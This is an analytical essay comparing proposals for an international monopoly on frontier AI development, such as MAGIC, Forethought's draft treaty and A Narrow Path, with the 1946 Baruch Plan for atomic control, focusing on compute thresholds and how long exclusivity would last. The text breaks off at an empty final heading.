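# Permanent and transitional international monopolies on frontier AI development

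## What an international monopoly on frontier AI would be

An international monopoly on frontier AI is an arrangement in which states give one jointly run body the sole legal right to develop the most capable AI and forbid everyone else, including companies and governments, from doing so. Researchers have published detailed proposals since at least 2023, but no state has adopted one. The proposals share many mechanisms but differ on whether the sole right should ever expire, a difference that often goes unmentioned. A body that holds the right for ten years is a very different institution from one that holds it permanently.

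Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. The term may cover a model that can write software, plan and hold a conversation, but not a program that reads medical scans or flags fraud, however good it gets. The 28 governments at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit started from much the same idea, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*.

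Most of the plans concern future systems, first artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. Definitions of both vary. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines AGI in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, and do them more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. It acknowledges that many people use the term for something much weaker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

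### A sole developer and a ban on everyone else

An international monopoly would combine a single facility for training advanced AI with a ban on training it anywhere else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose both in an early plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. The facility would be highly secure and open to the world's leading researchers, and member states would write the ban into law. *MAGIC* argues that testing a finished system may come too late, because its abilities can grow quickly during training. Somebody therefore has to watch the training and be able to abort it, and a single site makes that feasible.

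Without the ban, the joint facility would be one more competitor, probably a slow one. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to carry a "safety tax," meaning that they take longer to develop and sell less well than systems whose makers simply add computing power. A careful laboratory would therefore lose in an open market. The facility's discoveries could also make matters worse outside it. If its researchers found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model and the method leaked, anyone with a large model could use it to build something far more capable.

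Without the developer, states would accept the restrictions of a ban and have no benefits to share. The MAGIC plan relies on shared benefits, with medical discoveries early on and wider economic gains later, to persuade countries to join and stay. Under Forethought's design, countries that verifiably stay out of frontier training get cheap access to the project's models and a share of its equity, while those that don't lose all AI-related trade.

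A joint developer defeats its own purpose without a ban, but a ban is coherent on its own if one is willing to do without the technology. Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, has since moved toward a ban alone, asking governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot.

Monopolies can also be more or less exclusive. Forethought's draft treaty would let members train models above its limit if the project approves and inspectors verify that the new model will not be able to do much AI research by itself.

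### Why computation is the point of control

To be enforceable, a ban must limit something inspectors can count, such as the arithmetic used to train a model. Developers train a modern AI model by running a vast amount of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training the largest models takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a legal limit on the number of these operations.

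Hausenloy and colleagues give the usual reasons for controlling computing power rather than data or algorithms. It is physical and easy to detect, and every method of building AI uses it. Cloud companies, which rent computing power to most AI developers, already track the size of the jobs they run, so a government could order them to refuse the largest. Few actors can assemble enough chips on their own. The paper cites an estimate of probably around 30 by Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, the scarce input through which states once controlled atomic technology.

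MAGIC sets two limits on training. National governments impose audits and reporting duties on training above the lower limit. Training above the higher limit is illegal outside the joint facility. The monopoly therefore covers only training above the higher limit, and companies can still train models below it.

There is much less agreement on where to set the threshold. The MAGIC paper suggested 10^24 FLOP in October 2023, while Forethought's draft treaty of January 2026 suggests 10^27, a thousand times more. Both plans allow the threshold to change. Hausenloy and colleagues expect it to fall, since better algorithms will achieve the same ability with less computation, and they admit that a compute limit could stop working if strong models become small and cheap. Neither plan mentions that whoever sets the threshold can widen the monopoly by lowering it, or nearly end it by raising it, without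 changing the treaty's duration.

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, prefers to measure ability itself. Its *People must remain in control of the future* suggests thresholds based on perplexity, which gauges how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Perplexity tracks what people worry about better than FLOP does. But nobody can measure it until at least part of the training has happened, whereas an inspector can count chips in advance.

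Limits on training don't stop anyone from copying a finished model. Whoever copies the weights can run and modify the system, and Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that a provider cannot recall weights once they leave its control. A successful theft could end a monopoly at any time, whatever its treaty provided. Every serious plan therefore includes heavy security. MAGIC would cut its machines off from the internet and vet its scientists as weapons laboratories do. Forethought would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, so that no one could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This measure mainly guards against the United States.

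### Three reasons for wanting one

Advocates want to end racing, to gain time for safety work, and to keep any one country or company from dominating the rest.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two dangers of a state racing to develop AI. It may lose control of its AI, which endangers everyone, or it may succeed and threaten the survival of its rivals. Companies face competitive pressure on a smaller scale. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety and security work, at "a real competitive cost". Neither source calls for a monopoly. OpenAI favors common standards among competitors, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

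A developer with no rivals can pause to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the aims its developers intend, including when it could do otherwise. The British government's AI Security Institute has warned that on the current path AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports. Forethought calls for "at least a short-term monopoly" on these grounds, and thinks that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that might follow once AI systems do AI research.

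The plans would use the time in nearly opposite ways, however. MAGIC would start with models no stronger than existing ones, make them provably safe, expand slowly, and stop if the proof failed. Forethought's project would run training perhaps three to ten times larger than companies otherwise would, to get decisively ahead and be able to slow down later. The note acknowledges that this would bring AGI sooner. A reader who supports a monopoly to slow AI down should check which kind is being proposed.

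The fear of domination concerns what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly" on power, in which one state uses AI to gain weapons or surveillance that put its rivals at its mercy. An international body would share control among several governments, though not necessarily evenly. Forethought's proposal gives the United States 52% of the votes, on grounds of political realism, and requires a two-thirds majority, plus the consent of two-thirds of the founders, for the largest decisions. The United States could therefore block any of those decisions and make most of the others alone. Forethought's note also lists concentration of power among its main concerns about the proposal, since a body created to prevent domination would itself have the means to dominate.

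Some of these motives last longer than others. Time for safety work is useful until that work is done, but rivalry between states may continue long afterward.

### What a monopoly is not

Under licensing, many developers may build frontier AI if they meet the conditions. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) sets out a version with national regulation and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Such an agency checks developers' work but does not build frontier systems itself.

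A pause stops everyone from building for a time, whereas a ban may be imposed without any plan to restart. In November 2026, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The "CERN for AI" idea borrows from the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where many countries share equipment that none would buy alone. Sharing a laboratory does not ban others from doing the same work. CERN itself agreed in October 2026 to build a model for collider physics with the French company Mistral, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, and wants the whole physics community to benefit. The agreement does not stop other laboratories from training their own models. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for control through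 concentrated resources, but the precedent is weaker than it seems. CERN has few rivals because colliders are extremely expensive, but several companies already build frontier AI, so an international project could get exclusivity only by law.

### Four places the world could end up

| End state | Who may build superhuman AI | How long the rule lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent monopoly | One international body | Without end |
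| Transitional monopoly | One international body, and afterwards whoever the successor rules allow | Until a date, an event or a scheduled renegotiation |
| Permanent prohibition | Nobody, including any international body | Without end |
| Several developers under common limits | Any developer that keeps within the limits | As long as states or companies uphold them; the limits can move |

Strictly speaking, a transitional monopoly is a temporary stage, and another arrangement must follow it, perhaps many developers, a prohibition, or another term of monopoly. It belongs in the comparison because its designers accept exclusivity only on the understanding that it will end.

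Common limits have the widest range of backers. The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a series of meetings among AI scientists, would require developers to show their own national authorities that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. An international body would set standards and could in time enforce them, for example by making market access depend on compliance. OpenAI wants a ceiling on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and would raise it as safeguards improve. It argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. That concern would apply equally to a system built by an international monopoly.

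An international monopoly on frontier AI can be permanent, indefinite or transitional. The difference would matter if, by 2060, all the members believed that national laboratories could safely take part. A permanent monopoly might rest on a treaty that allows no withdrawal and no amendment of its exclusivity clause, so members would have to break or replace the treaty. MAGIC is indefinite because the plan names no end date, and the monopoly would continue until its members agreed to end it. Forethought's draft is transitional. It is labelled an interim arrangement and requires definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner, so its members would have had to reconsider the monopoly well before 2060.

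In practice, a member that likes the status quo can preserve an indefinite monopoly by withholding consent to change, whereas members who want a monopoly to continue past an expiry date must gather the votes to extend it. A scheduled renegotiation falls somewhere between the two, and Forethought's draft doesn't specify a default if the talks fail.

### No such body exists

As of early December 2026, no institution holds an exclusive right to develop frontier AI, and no government is proposing a treaty that would create one. The new intergovernmental body closest to such an institution is the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding treaty in July. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives a later total of 38. It lists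 the organization's tasks as exchanging technology, coordinating national strategies and running joint projects, and mentions no power to stop anyone from developing AI.

In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set AI standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Britain has its own plan, the "Manchester Compact", which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* bases on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. Britain aims for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. The United States already has reservations about the plan, according to Enikos'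 *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), and President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

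## The Baruch Plan and atomic control with no end date

The United States proposed an international monopoly of this kind over atomic energy in 1946. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as the American representative, asked the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to set up an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a bomb, and nations would give up the right to do that work themselves. Baruch named no date or event that would end this arrangement.

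Most of the plan came from *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which five consultants had written for the State Department that winter. They worked it out in a little over seven weeks, after visiting the American bomb plants. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the others were three company executives and the head of a public power agency. Historians call their report the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

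### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants began with the same idea as most people at the time, a treaty banning atomic bombs, with inspectors to check that nations complied. They eventually rejected it unanimously.

Atomic power and atomic bombs need much of the same work. Both start from uranium ore, and a reactor that supplies heat can also make plutonium for a bomb. A treaty that banned only bombs would let each nation do most of the work of building one, and only its own good faith would keep it from finishing. Inspectors would have to judge the purpose of the work at every stage from mine to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough.

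Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they inspected. The consultants doubted that an agency that only inspected could know that much, because the science was moving fast and nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of. They also did not think good scientists would want the job, and they compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads. One estimate called for 300 inspectors at a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium. The inspectors would question staff of every rank, and the system would also have to track where scientists, and probably students, were working.

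They saw rivalry as the main difficulty. Nations that compete for uranium suspect one another, and a nation that suspects its neighbor of cheating has a reason to cheat first. Inspectors who challenged a nation's good faith every day would worsen the suspicion.

The plan's remedy was to change what counted as a violation. If nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine learns very little about its purpose. But if only an international body may mine uranium, any other mine is a "red light", and nobody has to prove what the owner intended. The plan still includes inspection, but in a much smaller role.

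The consultants also considered making all atomic research illegal, but thought people's urge to know would defeat any such ban. They also thought an agency that only enforced prohibitions would soon fall behind, while one that built reactors and looked for new ore would attract able people and notice new dangers early. For the same reasons, they gave the Authority the job of researching bombs. They argued that not knowing what such weapons might become was itself dangerous, and that somebody other than rival nations had to find out.

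### Dangerous work and safe work

Giving the Authority a complete monopoly would have been simpler, but the consultants wrote in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, transcribed by Famous Trials, that it "would be hard to live under". They thought people would resent its restrictions, which might in time weaken support for the security system, so they proposed keeping the monopoly narrow. This is the closest the report comes to discussing how long exclusivity could last.

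They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of three problems in making a bomb, or could do so after subtle alterations. The problems were getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the rare form of uranium that bombs use), and making a weapon from the result. Four kinds of work met the test:

- finding, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
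- enriching uranium
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it
- research and development on atomic explosives

Nations, universities and companies could do the rest under license. That included radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors that could never produce enough material for a bomb. The consultants also included, with less confidence, large power stations burning fuel that the Authority had first made unfit for weapons.

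The safe work depended on fuel that only the Authority's dangerous plants could make. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe station would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous plant. If atomic power grew large, they wrote, "about half of it will inevitably be an international monopoly".

### What denaturing was supposed to allow

Denaturing was a technique for making nuclear fuel unfit for weapons by mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element have different atomic weights but the same chemistry, so ordinary chemical processing cannot separate them. A country that wanted a bomb would need a separation plant like the one the United States had built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, though smaller. If denaturing worked, the Authority could lease fuel for power stations to any country under light supervision. Some writers on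 AI would like to copy this arrangement for AI services.

The consultants admitted that a determined country could reverse denaturing, and that better bomb designs might one day use denatured material without reversing it. The public took more comfort from denaturing than the consultants had intended. The State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release issued on 9 April, carried a clarification by twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer. They thought that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. But unless it was reasonably certain that no such plants already existed, they thought it unwise to count on denaturing for even one year's delay. In some cases, denaturing would weaken a bomb without preventing it. Baruch told the Commission that the public seemed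 to have overestimated the value of denaturing.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They call denaturing a misguided bet on a speculative technical fix, and think people could plausibly have seen this at the time. That seems right, although the consultants had at least allowed for its failure by insisting that the line between safe and dangerous activities would have to move. If their plan had taken effect and denaturing had then proved unworkable, power stations would have counted as dangerous and the monopoly would have grown to include them.

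### The Authority's powers and Baruch's changes

The Authority was to be a body under the United Nations with its own charter and an international staff. In both versions, only the Authority could research atomic explosives, and it would license others to do safer work. Baruch's version, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), differs mainly on ownership and on what happens after a violation.

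| | Consultants' report, March 1946 | Baruch's address, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium | The Authority owns or leases all useful deposits and does all the mining | The Authority has "dominion" over supplies; the form of control varies with the deposit |
| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority builds, owns and runs them | The Authority manages them completely and owns what they produce |
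| Access to suspicious sites | The Authority might present its evidence to an international court | Its qualified representatives have assured freedom of access |
| Violations | An unmistakable warning, after which other nations take countermeasures | Penalties that the treaty fixes in advance, with no veto |

In his address, Baruch asked for as little interference as possible with existing private and state arrangements, and he left the pattern of control to depend on geology and economics. Zaidi and Dafoe say that he shifted mining and refining to private industry, but he left room for private mining and did not quite propose it.

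Baruch's main addition was penalties for possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, or running a dangerous project without its license. The UN Charter lets any of the five great powers veto a penalty, and Baruch asked them to give up that veto for these violations. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, thought this demand was pointless because the other nations could respond to a broken treaty as they saw fit, including by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant, and add that Baruch had emphasized it so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

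Neither version relied on force to protect the plants. Barnard and colleagues expected any UN guard to offer little more than token resistance to the host country. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have their own. That country would also need a year or more after the seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war. Baruch thought it might produce one bomb in twelve months, or sooner with secret preparation.

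### Stages into control

Both texts describe a transition in stages, which readers of recent AI proposals could easily mistake for a plan to end international control. The stages set out how the United States would hand its position over to the Authority, and none of them has the Authority handing anything back. The consultants wrote in 1946 that the American monopoly could not be permanent, and that within five to twenty years the situation would have changed profoundly whatever the United States did.

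The Authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them, because the consultants held that no later step could work otherwise. It would then take control of production plants, and finally of explosives. The United States would share its knowledge on a similar schedule. Negotiators would get enough theory to understand the proposal. The Authority would get most of the remaining science once it existed and industrial methods before it ran plants, and would learn how to build the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosure might save a well-equipped country as much as a year in a five-year program.

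The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start, and left the stopping date as a matter for high policy. If the plan collapsed halfway, the plants would still be on American soil. Baruch kept this structure and asked that the charter either fix the stages or provide a method for moving from one to the next.

The order of the steps favored the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a "hidden U.S. veto," in which the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources early, while the United States would give up little until late and could abandon the process in between. Wallace made much the same complaint in 1946. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

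### What the texts say about time

Neither text has a fixed term, a scheduled renegotiation, a procedure for amending the charter or a withdrawal clause. They do contain four provisions that a reader might mistake for one of these.

The first is revision of the boundary between dangerous and safe activities. The consultants wanted a plan "readily capable of extension or contraction" and expected this boundary to shift in either direction. They left open whether the member nations, a UN organ such as the Security Council, or the Authority itself would move it. In his seventh point, Baruch likewise asked for constant re-examination. In principle, enough contraction would leave the Authority with nothing under its exclusive control. But most of the cases the consultants discussed involve expansion, with new materials coming under control or nations losing an activity that had turned out to be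 dangerous.

The consultants also wrote that a scheme of control needed a reasonable prospect of remaining valid "for the next decade or two". They were referring to their technical assumption that only uranium and thorium mattered. If other materials became usable, they expected to add them to the existing system, which they thought would be far easier than setting up the system in the first place.

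The consultants also planned carefully for the Authority's collapse. One of their criteria was that a nation such as the United States should still be relatively secure if the plan failed, and scattering the plants served that purpose. They made no plans for an orderly end. A UN organ would review the Authority's conduct and spending, roughly as congressional committees review American agencies, but they did not give it the task of deciding whether the monopoly should continue.

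These omissions are weaker evidence than they look, because the consultants said they were not writing a charter and left most questions of organization to negotiation. A treaty based on their report might have had an amendment clause. The Authority is therefore best described, like MAGIC, as an indefinite monopoly. Its members could have ended it together, but a single state would have found it much harder to leave. It would have had to take over the Authority's plants on its territory or build its own, and Baruch's list of offenses included both. Neither text covers a state that formally renounced the treaty first, but without a veto, even a great power could not have counted on blocking the penalties.

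### Why they saw no natural end

Neither Baruch nor the consultants explained the omission, so the reasons have to come from the rest of their argument.

The consultants thought the danger was a fact of physics. Uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and they did not expect later discoveries to change that. No amount of research could make a uranium mine harmless. Denaturing did not solve this, because someone still had to make the fuel before denaturing it.

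The knowledge of how to make bombs would not go away either. The consultants believed that other countries would learn it within years. After that, a nation that regained the right to mine and enrich uranium would be closer to a bomb than it had been in 1946, and its neighbors would have more reason to worry.

The end of war is the only event in these texts that might have made the Authority unnecessary. Baruch said the solution lay in eliminating war, and the consultants hoped their scheme would grow into the kind of cooperation that might end it. Both presented the Authority as a means of ending war, but neither proposed closing it once war had ended.

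### The vote and what followed

The Soviet Union answered within days with its own plan, which put destroying existing bombs first and kept the veto. In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the abstentions as an effective veto. They place the vote in the Security Council, but they count twelve votes, and the Council then had eleven members.

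Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026). The United Nations dissolved the Commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency took up partial measures in 1957. The two superpowers had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Britain, France and China had tested their own by the end of 1964.

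Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed even if some of the causes had been absent. By mid-1946 the American government had lost hope in the talks and continued them for propaganda. Many American officials regarded the bomb as a winning weapon and expected the United States to be the only country with it for years. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and that he and his foreign minister followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Better policymaking would probably not have helped, because the Soviet Union would have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to its existence.

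Signore Galilei concludes from the episode that, for AI, a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The episode gives this limited support. It is a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe warn, and a different shock could have produced a different outcome. The partial measures also came only after the arms race was well under way. The case offers no evidence on whether a monopoly with no end date would have lasted or gone wrong, because the Authority was never created.

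### How far the case carries over to AI

Three of the 1946 premises carry over fairly well to AI: its peaceful and dangerous uses share most of their development, states are rivals that doubt one another's word, and a ban on an act is easier to enforce than a ban on a purpose. The compute thresholds in the MAGIC plan and in Forethought's draft treaty work much like the consultants' rule on mines, since an unapproved training run above the limit is a violation whatever the developer wants the model for.

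The split between dangerous and safe work carries over less well to AI. The properties that make uranium or plutonium explode are partly distinct from those that make it a good fuel, so a chemist could hope to make the material useless for bombs but keep it usable as fuel. A general-purpose model finds software flaws with the same skill whether its user means to repair or exploit them. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI is already a major economic technology, mostly in private hands, whereas in the 1940s states ran the atomic industry and nobody knew what it would be worth. The consultants thought people would find an atomic monopoly hard to live under, though it covered a far smaller part of the economy than AI does.

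The largest difference is scarcity. The consultants relied on uranium being indispensable and found in a limited number of places. They wrote that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay, iron or some other common material. Chips are scarce and countable for now, but no law of physics fixes how many a dangerous model needs, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect better algorithms to keep reducing the number. AI therefore becomes a little more like the clay case each year. The consultants hoped that their surveyors would need less access to other countries over time, as they ruled out one region after another. Inspectors enforcing an AI monopoly would probably need more access the longer it lasted, because they would have to watch ever smaller collections of chips.

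Stolen model weights can be copied without limit, whereas stolen plutonium is enough for only so many bombs. The seizure of a plant was a tolerable risk under the 1946 plan because other nations would have about a year to respond. A government that seized a finished AI model and had the chips to run it could start using it almost at once, so spreading facilities among the members would protect them much less.

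Once a country can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops adding to a state's power. If they are right, the temptation to break out of an AI monopoly would not fade over time. Some of their other comparisons are more favorable to AI control. In 2021, they judged that the great powers knew more about one another than Washington and Moscow had in 1946, and that their interests were less completely opposed.

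Another difference is that alignment is a technical problem that may have a solution, whereas no discovery could have made uranium harmless. This holds even if Zaidi and Dafoe are right that AI accidents are harder to manage than nuclear ones because AI systems, unlike bombs, adapt. A treaty meant only to buy time for alignment could be written to expire once the problem was solved.

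## How long exclusivity lasts in published AI proposals

People who draft AI treaties have written far more about compute limits and inspections than about how long the arrangements should last. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals published since 2023, compares them on risk thresholds, regulations, types of agreement and five processes such as auditing and verification, but not on duration. Under the review's own proposal, developers above a compute threshold would face rigorous oversight, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause their work, but there would be no sole developer.

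When a plan does set a time limit, the limit usually applies to the ban on building superhuman AI, not to the monopoly. For example, a treaty might forbid superintelligence until somebody can show that it is safe, and give one laboratory the sole right to work on it. If the laboratory succeeds, the ban is no longer needed, but several plans leave open whether anyone else may then build superintelligence.

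Hausenloy and colleagues give MAGIC no end date. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) makes a worldwide ban depend on safety evidence. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the advocacy group ControlAI, sets its time limits in years. So does AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), although it would leave several companies building AI. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan has the most explicit deadline, by which members would have to agree on a replacement for the treaty.

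| Plan | Date | Who may develop the most advanced AI | Stated duration | What ends or changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | October 2023 | MAGIC alone | None | No procedure; the compute limit should fall over time |
| Draft treaty by Miotti | November 2023 | Nobody; a future agency does research | No fixed term; yearly review | The agency may lift the compute limit on "compelling evidence" of safety; a state may leave on six months' notice |
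| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | Nobody may build superintelligence at first; a joint laboratory comes later | No superintelligence "for the next 20 years"; the executive summary has no term for the laboratory | Progress from one phase to the next |
| Intelsat for AGI, by Forethought | January 2026 | The project, and members it approves | Interim, until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner | "Definitive arrangements", with no default if talks fail |
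| Plan A, by AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Several companies in several countries | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 | No monopoly to end |

### MAGIC names no end date

The idea of a single protected site for dangerous AI research predates MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues cite two sources from 2023. One is an April essay in the *Financial Times* by Ian Hogarth, a British investor, who sketched an "Island" for such work. The other is a note on governing superintelligence that OpenAI's leaders published in May. Informal pieces like these, written before anyone has to draft rules, rarely address how long exclusivity would last.

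The MAGIC paper is closer to a charter, but it has no term, no scheduled review and no provision for a member that wants to leave. Its abstract presents MAGIC as a regime that can "lay the groundwork for long-term, safe regulation of advanced AI", which could mean that something else eventually replaces it. The paper later explains how members could make the ban on outside training "sustainable in the long-term" by monitoring advanced chips and restricting exports of the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them to countries outside the agreement. These measures seem meant to last decades rather than a few years.

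MAGIC would first build systems for particular scientific problems. If those proved safe enough, it would go on to general-purpose ones, and if not, it would wait. No one else would gain the right to develop frontier AI in either case. The paper also calls for non-compete clauses, again with no time limit, to keep scientists out of similar projects after they leave. If the members dissolved the monopoly, these clauses could preserve part of it.

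Hausenloy and colleagues describe MAGIC as one possible scenario and leave the legislative rules to others, so their proposal does not decide in favor of permanence. They conclude that "the aim is not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship," and that stewardship could be permanent or temporary.

### A ban that depends on evidence

In November 2023, a month after the MAGIC paper, its co-author Miotti published a complete draft treaty. The treaty's introduction describes MAGIC as a way to hold back "godlike AI" until experts and policymakers are confident that people can develop and deploy it safely. So Miotti, at least, thought of the restriction as temporary. But in the MAGIC paper, that confidence allows only MAGIC itself to go further.

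Under the treaty, states would prohibit any system above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. They would also prohibit human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence for civilian and military purposes, regardless of how much computation went into them. They would then negotiate in good faith to set up an agency to verify compliance, research how to control very powerful systems and adjust the compute limits. The treaty would come into force 60 days after the second country ratified it.

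Article 6 is the closest thing to an end condition in the 2023 plans. The upper limit on compute "may be lifted if the agency acquires compelling evidence" that "they" can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. "They" seems to mean the agency. If so, evidence that a careful international agency can build superintelligence safely could lift the limit for everyone, including developers with no such record. Development above the limit would go from prohibited to open to all, without a stage in which one body has the exclusive right to build.

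Read literally, the treaty would keep its ban on AGI and superintelligence even after a favorable finding, because the ban is in Article 2 and the lifting clause covers only the compute limit. States could again run enormous training jobs, but not use them to build AGI or superintelligence. This is surely a drafting slip, and a lawyer could fix it by specifying who may build these systems after the finding. That would require choosing between a monopoly and open development, which the draft does not do.

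It is also unclear who decides whether to change the limits. The states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them, but Article 6 makes the agency responsible for adjusting them. Since the agency would also do the safety research, it would be judging its own evidence. It could keep finding the evidence insufficient in order to preserve its position, or find it sufficient too early because it wanted to build. The draft has no outside body to check either finding.

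Miotti's treaty has no fixed term, but a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must explain those events, and the withdrawal takes effect six months after notice. A government that expected to win a race could therefore leave lawfully, though its rivals would have time to respond. According to its *Summary*, the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, also allows withdrawal and adds an amendment procedure, which Miotti's text lacks. Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. A member that left and resumed frontier training would lose its good standing, and with it all AI-related trade.

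The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, sorts AI by risk. Only an international joint laboratory could work on very high-risk AI, and nobody could work on extreme-risk AI until sufficient safety measures existed. That condition applies only to the ban on extreme-risk AI, not to the laboratory's exclusive right to work on very high-risk AI. The rules are meant to start with a core group of countries and eventually cover every country, with the parties improving them step by step.

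### Twenty years in *A Narrow Path*

Miotti's proposals have handled the length of exclusivity in three ways. MAGIC had no end, his treaty used an evidence test, and ControlAI's later plan set a number of years. Wood's *The Narrow Path* (2024) credits him as lead author of that plan.

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and create institutions that stop the development of AI that people cannot control. In Phase 1, they build international institutions that can withstand rivalry between states and secret projects. In Phase 2, people develop the science of powerful AI that stays under human control, including ways to measure intelligence and engineer systems that are safe by design.

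*A Narrow Path* states that the measures in its Phase 0, with correct execution, "should prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years." This is a forecast of how long the measures would work, and they do not lapse when the time is up. The twenty years are a minimum, since the proposal was meant to solve the problem for "at least 20 years." Had governments adopted Phase 0 in 2024, the period would have run to 2044. None did, and if a government acted in 2028, the period would run to 2048.

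When the plan was announced on the forum LessWrong, readers raised two doubts about how long its measures would hold. One argued that regulators can't easily block better algorithms by monitoring large data centers, which would make twenty years optimistic. Another expected the rule against AIs that improve other AIs to be either too unpopular to introduce or too weak to matter. The authors answered that the rule covers only "found systems", meaning software produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by people. A third reader pointed out that this definition includes ChatGPT and almost every other useful AI system. Elected governments could find it hard to enforce such a rule for twenty years, because it would affect products most of their voters use.

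The joint laboratory, GUARD, belongs to Phase 1. One reader summed up the plan as a shared research project with "a ban on competitors", which would make GUARD a monopoly during that phase. The executive summary does not explain what happens to the ban in Phase 2. It describes a world that has prevented "rogue superintelligence" and has a stable international system in place, which is consistent with either a permanent or a transitional monopoly. If "rogue" covers every developer outside the official system, GUARD's exclusivity would be permanent. If it covers only developers who ignore the new science of safety, others could build superintelligence by following that science, and the monopoly would be transitional.

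### A deadline for new talks

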